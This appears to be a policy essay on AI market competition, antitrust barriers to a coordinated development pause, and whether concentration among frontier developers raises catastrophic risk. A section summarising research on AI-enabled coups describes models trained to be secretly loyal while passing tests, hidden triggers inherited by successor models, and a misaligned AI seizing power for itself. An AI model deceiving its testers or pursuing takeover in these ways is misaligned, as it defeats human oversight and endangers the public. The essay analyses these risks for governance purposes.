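The closest counterpart in AI is a company that certifies or audits other companies' systems. Under the Android decision, independent certifiers may assess rival assistants. If assistant developers can choose and pay their certifiers, each certifier will have a reason to be lenient, like a garage in New York. A regulator could instead assign certifiers and pay them from a common fund. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar reform among pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. The auditors reported more honestly, and the factories they inspected reduced their pollution.

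The emissions study is less informative about competition between model developers, because the New York garages could please a customer whose car polluted too much only by breaking the rules. Some customers prefer a model that refuses less, and a developer might relax its safeguards to win them. But most refusals that annoy customers concern harmless requests, so competition could also lead developers to make their safeguards more precise.

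### What competition has done to safety promises

Developers' policies show that they take rivals into account. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited that decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

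*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic argued that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation the world lacks. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Gan's model partly supports the argument against pausing alone. If one of three developers slows to the coordinated pace, the others slow only somewhat, and risk falls by 27% as much as it would under a rule for everyone.

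Competition has not stopped every form of restraint. Two months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because of its hacking ability. Withholding a model from sale costs revenue, but the developer can still use it internally and keep up with its rivals. A developer that pauses development can also fall behind, which may be why companies find a pause harder to promise.

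In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI development. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 people signed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Another signer from OpenAI, Alex Zhao, feared that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks. The signers know the industry well, but their letter is evidence of their fears and does not measure how much competition has reduced safety.

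### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further and asked for binding rules. In June 2026 he called for mandatory tests of risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He opposes a general pause, but in September he called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, supported the idea. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would place evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. The law would also make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

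Critics call this regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to protect itself from competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's plans to an approval process designed by a drug company and too expensive for makers of generic drugs. It particularly objects to restrictions on open-source models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the same charge against the November plan.

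The charge that safety rules protect incumbents has some force, because testing has fixed costs that burden a small developer more than Anthropic. A rule that blocks the release of dangerous models would also be especially hard on open-weight developers, who cannot add monitoring after release. But Anthropic's interest in a rule does not show that the rule is unnecessary, and the rule's details are better evidence of whether it protects incumbents. Tests that apply only to the most capable models, with public criteria and free access to testing for small developers, would keep out few competitors. A waiting period would mainly affect companies at the frontier, including Anthropic.

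An access mandate could offset some of the remaining advantage. If safety rules made it too expensive for a small company to build its own frontier model, a neutrality rule could at least let it use another company's model on fair terms. The small company would then add competition in applications without joining the race to build frontier models.

The government has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed a safety accord with President Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as internal controls, audits and board oversight.

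Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and does not limit speed, so each signatory gains as much from hurrying as before. The accord could still reduce risk by increasing safety work. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every developer devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, even though developers respond by racing faster. If developers also followed a common rule on pace, the chance would be 4%.

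### Why an agreement to pause may be illegal

If developers agreed on a common pace themselves, they might break antitrust law. Section 1 of America's Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output, which a joint pause closely resembles.

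Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and other developers pause similar work. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement that could violate antitrust law. A contract between the companies carries the greatest risk. Companies could instead each sign a contract with the same auditor, which would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. If a law required the pause, complying would not violate antitrust law.

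The measures that make a pause believable, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. Safety may not be a defence. In a 1978 case, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to arguments about catastrophic AI risks. But a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general who can sue even if federal officials do not.

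Most other safety cooperation carries less legal risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* concludes that joint testing and sharing incident reports would probably survive a challenge, though uncertainty still deters companies. Exchanging release dates or pricing plans would be riskier, because rivals could use them to avoid competing. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that joint research ventures and organisations that set technical standards are judged under the rule of reason. Developers that worked through such an organisation on common protocols for agents would have some protection. The Act does not cover restrictions on output, so Felstead's paper suggests a narrow exception for pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to specific dangers.

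AI companies have asked for much more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. By "moat-digging," the administration means that the companies want to protect themselves from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Businesses also disagree about whether an exemption is necessary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion.

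Four AI developers already face a lawsuit claiming that they coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement, and public statements in favour of slowing down are not enough alone. But the suit came within weeks of the companies' leaders supporting a slowdown, which makes Felstead's point about deterrence more concrete.

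A broad exemption would be a mistake because it would let the largest developers decide together when to stop improving their products, and perhaps which rivals to exclude, with safety as the justification. A narrow exemption for sharing information about dangers would carry much less risk. A law is a better way to impose a pause than an agreement between companies, because it binds developers that would not have signed and lets the public contest its terms.

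Such a law should also specify what happens to customers during a pause. Developers could keep selling the models they had already released, and Gan points out that slower research frees computing power for customers. A developer would then find it harder to justify cutting off a competitor by citing scarce capacity, as Anthropic did with Windsurf.

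## Is concentration a catastrophic risk that a mandate would reduce?

Even if a law slowed every developer equally, a few companies would still control the strongest AI systems. The people who control those systems might use them to seize power. Many services might also fail at once because they depend on the same flawed model. Developers might also use their political influence to block a rule that would have prevented a disaster. Whether a mandate would reduce these risks depends on which layer it opens, because hundreds of competing applications can still rely on two or three models.

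### How a small group might seize power

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators need other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can delay or leak an illegal order. A leader who could replace these people with AI systems would no longer need their cooperation. The paper describes three ways this could happen.

The simplest is open loyalty. A head of state might insist that military AI systems obey the head of state personally, whatever the law says about the chain of command. Armies would normally be cautious, but fear of a foreign rival could make them deploy autonomous weapons before they had good safeguards.

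A company's chief executive, or a few of its staff, might also train a model to be secretly loyal to them while behaving lawfully in tests. If that model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. The army might later buy the company's systems, test them, find nothing wrong and put them in charge of weapons.

The third route is exclusive access. Once AI can do most AI research, a developer with a small lead might pull far ahead. Its leaders could then have the equivalent of a vast staff of expert strategists, hackers and weapons designers that no one else could match. They might use it to take over military computers or plan a coup in detail.

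Each route has weak points. A lead in software does not immediately produce weapons, and ordinary police and soldiers could arrest the plotters. That protection will shrink as armies automate, since plotters could take over existing weapons instead of building their own. Secret loyalties are unproven. Researchers can plant simple hidden triggers in a model, but a loyalty that guides complex plans and survives several generations of retraining would be much harder to create. The plotters would also have to hide it from their colleagues.

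The AI might not obey the plotters either. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant thought a coup attempt would make it easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust it and could not easily use people to control it. The participant also noted, however, that a successful coup would suggest the AI had done as it was told.

A head of state may be better placed than a company to attempt a coup, and competition between developers would do little to stop a leader who already commands the army. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person control enough of it to stage a coup. They also want developers to share capabilities with several independent groups and check their models for secret loyalties.

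### How often different models make the same mistake

A flaw in one widely used model can affect every service built on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such models as single points of failure across health care, finance and education. Using models from different developers should limit the damage, but only if those models fail in different ways.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) used multiple-choice questions to test whether models make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they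 came from different companies.

They also simulated employers who use AI to screen the same applicants for the same job, each interviewing the top quarter. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly selected model, about 20% got none. Some of this agreement is harmless, because good judges should agree about weak applicants, but the result shows that 20 separate decisions may differ very little.

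More recent experiments measure how much adding a model helps. If *n* models have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they reduce error about as much as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent models would. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had GPT, Claude and Grok models judge which of two answers was better. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Together they were right 93.3% of the time, compared with 92% for the average judge. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), three other models were equivalent to 1.8 independent ones.

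Asking a different model still helps more than asking the same one again. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to make rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.91 when both came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. By the same formula, 30 answers would be worth about 1.1 independent answers if they came from one model and 1.65 if they came from 30 different models.

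A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average.

Not every test finds such close agreement. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors over 62 tasks, though several other models in the test averaged 0.90. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that measured agreement depends heavily on which models and questions researchers choose, and on how much agreement they would expect from independent models, which could also make the same mistake when a question has a tempting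 wrong answer.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to allow for this in a comparison of 38 models on ten benchmarks. They estimated how tempting each wrong answer was from the other models' responses. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, excess agreement averaged 0.167 among the pairs whose writing had the most similar structure and 0.086 among the least similar pairs. So a buyer who wants a reliable backup could do better by testing how different two models are than by checking that they come from different companies. For safety, though, shared errors on tempting questions should still count, because having several models gives no protection in a case that misleads all of them.

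Multiple-choice tests are far removed from catastrophic risk. The financial trading experiments in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) are closer. The researchers gave seven models 64 market scenarios and compared the part of each model's trades that was not explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value. This part was more similar among more capable models, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. Averaging the trades of even an unlimited number of such models would leave about half the variance of a single model's trades.

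In simulated markets, AI traders at first kept prices closer to the true value than random traders did. Ross and colleagues then gave every AI trader commentary claiming that the true value was 25–30% lower than it appeared. When AI made up the whole market, the pricing error rose to five to seven times the level with random traders alone. Each simulation used only one family of models, so the results do not show how much a mixture would have reduced the error. But different models that read the same false commentary might well make the same mistake.

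The philosophy paper *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that relying on one algorithm is less harmful than critics suppose, and that comparisons with crop failure prove little. That may be right for hiring and lending, where one good algorithm could be better than several bad ones. The argument seems less reassuring about a hidden loyalty or a security flaw, because an attacker could trigger either in every copy at once.

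### Influence over a developer's own regulation

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) warns that a leading developer might lobby for rules that keep rivals out, and that concentration could increase regulatory capture. This could happen because, as the economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little to gain. By this reasoning, a few AI developers can organise more easily than the public. Governments also depend on the developers' staff to explain the technology.

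Regulatory capture is a less direct route to catastrophe. A developer would have to defeat or weaken a rule that would otherwise have helped prevent the catastrophe. Vipra and Korinek present capture as a possibility but do not measure it.

More competition might not solve the problem. Large coalitions can lobby too, as the letter in favour of open-weight models showed. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a future in which AI companies have thin profit margins and no monopoly power but are still "immensely powerful".

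A mandate could either weaken or strengthen a developer's political support. Companies with a legal right to use a model might campaign against its developer if it treated them badly. But if a safety rule threatened to restrict the model they depended on, they would probably side with the developer. AT&T's 1913 promise to interconnect with independent telephone companies left them similarly dependent on it.

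### Why fewer developers might be safer

Vipra and Korinek also consider the opposite view, that concentration may lead developers to give more weight to accidents and misuse, because competition can rush them. Fewer developers would also be easier to supervise. A regulator with 100 qualified inspectors could assign 20 to each of five frontier developers, but only about two to each of the 47 language-model developers that the OECD counts. There would be fewer sets of weights to protect from theft, and fewer companies would have to stop if a slowdown were needed.

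This argument is strong when the danger comes from careless companies or outside attackers, but much weaker when it comes from the government. In June 2026 the US government took two of the most advanced models off the market by giving orders to a single company. That kind of control would be very useful if a model turned out to be dangerous, but it would also help a head of state who wanted to abuse AI, who would need to pressure or replace only a few executives. Concentration is safer only if courts and legislatures can restrain whoever has that control.

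### Who sells the models that businesses use

The best-known market share figures come from Menlo Ventures. The table combines figures from its *2026* (2026), its earlier surveys (including Menlo Ventures, 2025), and its 2024 report, as quoted by Willison (2024).

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 50% | 12% | Not given |
| Late 2024 | 34% | 24% | Not given |
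| Mid-2025 | 25% | 32% | 20% |
| Late 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% |
| September 2026 | 31% | 55% | 9% |

The last two rows measure what businesses spend on API access, while the mid-2025 row measures how much they use each company's models, so small changes between rows mean little. But the rise in concentration over the last year is too large to dismiss as a result of this difference. The sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares, which economists often use to measure concentration, rose from 2,770 to 4,067 for these three companies. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

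*Global enterprise AI spending reaches $176.8 billion* (Yue, 2026), an article in China's *National Business Daily*, reports that Menlo's 2026 figures draw on a survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers. Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, so its figures are worth comparing with other data. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, puts OpenAI's share of business spending at about 56%, though it also found Anthropic gaining. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) counts paying customers among businesses that use the spending platform Ramp. In October 2026, 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, which had gained 2.2 percentage points in a month.

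The ranking also changes with the layer. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that of 162 businesses that named a main platform for building AI agents, 33% named OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's. A regulator would probably worry most about Anthropic if it looked only at API spending, and about OpenAI if it looked at agent platforms.

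Open-weight models are an alternative to all three companies, but they account for 19% of American businesses' AI use and 4% of their spending on models, according to Menlo Ventures. Spending on open models is concentrated too. Yue reports that 61% of it goes to one family, Moonshot's Kimi.

### Is the frontier a natural monopoly?

A market is a natural monopoly if one company can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. Vipra and Korinek thought the market for the most capable AI models tended toward natural monopoly, because these models cost a great deal to train and little to run. The average cost of an answer therefore falls as a developer gains customers. The best chips, data and staff are also scarce, which makes it harder for new companies to enter. They expected intense competition among less capable models, but proposed something like utility regulation for the most capable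 ones, including equal access and standards for safety and interoperability.

Goldstein and Salib disagree, mainly because they think competitors can cheaply copy the leader's performance six months later. OpenAI spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4. Less than two years later, DeepSeek trained V3, a better model, for just over $5 million, not counting earlier research. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. They also think that having more users no longer gives a developer a decisive advantage in data, because models now improve largely by practising on problems in virtual environments that engineers build.

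They also argue that training is cheap relative to the size of the market. In their example, a developer spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on running the model, and earns more than $10 billion. One company could then serve the whole market for $6 billion, while two would spend $7 billion in total because each has to train a model. Strictly speaking, that makes the market a natural monopoly, but the extra cost is only 17%, which a second company could easily recover if its model were somewhat better or different.

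The market figures partly support both sides. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of API spending rose from 67% to 86% in a year, which fits Vipra and Korinek's prediction for the frontier. But OpenAI lost its lead, and Google, which Goldstein and Salib say was the obvious candidate for AI monopolist in 2017, was down to 9%. So far the frontier looks very concentrated, but no company seems to have a secure hold on it.

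A developer that is only six months ahead can't overcharge customers for long, and Goldstein and Salib recommend doing nothing about market power for now. But six months of exclusive access might be enough for the coup plot that Davidson and colleagues describe, especially if AI were speeding up its own development.

### Ten applications on one model or three

Suppose ten companies each sell hospitals an application that runs on an AI model, and each model has a 1% chance per year of developing a flaw that disables every application using it. The ten applications might all run on one model, or they might be split among three, with four on one model and three on each of the others.

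| Arrangement | Chance that any application fails | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Three models with independent flaws | 3.0% | 0.0001% |
| Three models with flaws correlated at 0.56 | 1.9% | 0.56% |

The last row uses the correlation between the errors of the GPT, Claude and Grok judges and assumes that most joint failures have a single cause that affects all three models. Serious flaws might be more or less correlated than these errors, so the row is only illustrative.

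On average, one application fails every ten years in all three cases. Three models make small failures more common and a total failure less likely. That is usually better, because hospitals could probably send patients elsewhere if three or four applications failed, but not if all ten did. With the borrowed correlation, though, three models cut the chance of a total failure by less than half, whereas independent models would almost eliminate it.

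Suppose a neutrality rule makes it easier to start an application company, and 20 more build on the single model. The market for applications looks much healthier, but one flaw now disables 30 products instead of ten. The rule could help if it applied to every developer and gave each application company dependable access to a second supplier. But it would not require companies to pay for that second supplier, and most might rely on the best model alone.

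### What each mandate would reach

An order to open phones to rival assistants could reduce dependence on a single one. A fault in Gemini, or a decision to slant its political answers, could affect very many Android users. Rival assistants would limit that damage if they used different models. If most of them licensed the same model, users would have more brands but little protection from its flaws. Marciniak points out that even different models may run on the same cloud. Opening phones also would not change who controls the most capable models.

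A duty to sell model access would mainly spread power among application companies. Concentration in that market is a real problem. According to Menlo Ventures, annual spending on AI developers' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the coding market reached $10 billion. But the developer would still control the weights and, under most versions of the duty, any model it had not put on sale. A secret loyalty in the model would pass into every competing application built on it. If plotters had a more capable unreleased model, outsiders with API access to the older one would still be behind.

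Portability and common protocols help mostly by making it easier to switch or combine models, which limits the harm from a failure in one. They would also help an army buy AI from several suppliers. But having several suppliers offers no protection if all their systems obey the same commander, and a protocol that everyone uses can itself have a flaw.

Requiring developers to publish model weights would do the most to prevent exclusive access, because nobody could keep a published model to themselves. Outsiders could also search the model for a secret loyalty, though they might miss it. But to prevent exclusive access, the requirement would have to cover new models before their developers used them internally, which would greatly increase the danger from misuse. It might also make shared flaws more common, since thousands of companies could build on the same free model.

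| Mandate | Seizure of power | Shared flaws | Political influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening phones | Weakens one company's hold on users, but not on frontier models | Helps if assistants use different models | Slightly weakens phone makers |
| Selling model access | Little effect | Could help or harm, depending on whether customers use several models | Unclear, since customers may become allies |
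| Portability | Almost no effect | Helps a little after a failure | Slightly weakens providers that lock users in |
| Common protocols | Helps buyers use several suppliers | Helps if buyers mix models, but adds a shared protocol | Little effect |
| Disclosure of weights | Ends exclusive access to published models only | Harms if many companies use the same weights | Weakens the original developer |

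None of the five mandates would do much to limit a developer's control of an unreleased frontier model, the form of concentration that matters most for a coup. A narrower access duty could do more by requiring developers to let independent auditors examine their strongest internal models for secret loyalties, and to tell the legislature and the courts what those models can do. Because the auditors would work on the developer's own computers, the developer would not have to give its competitors anything.
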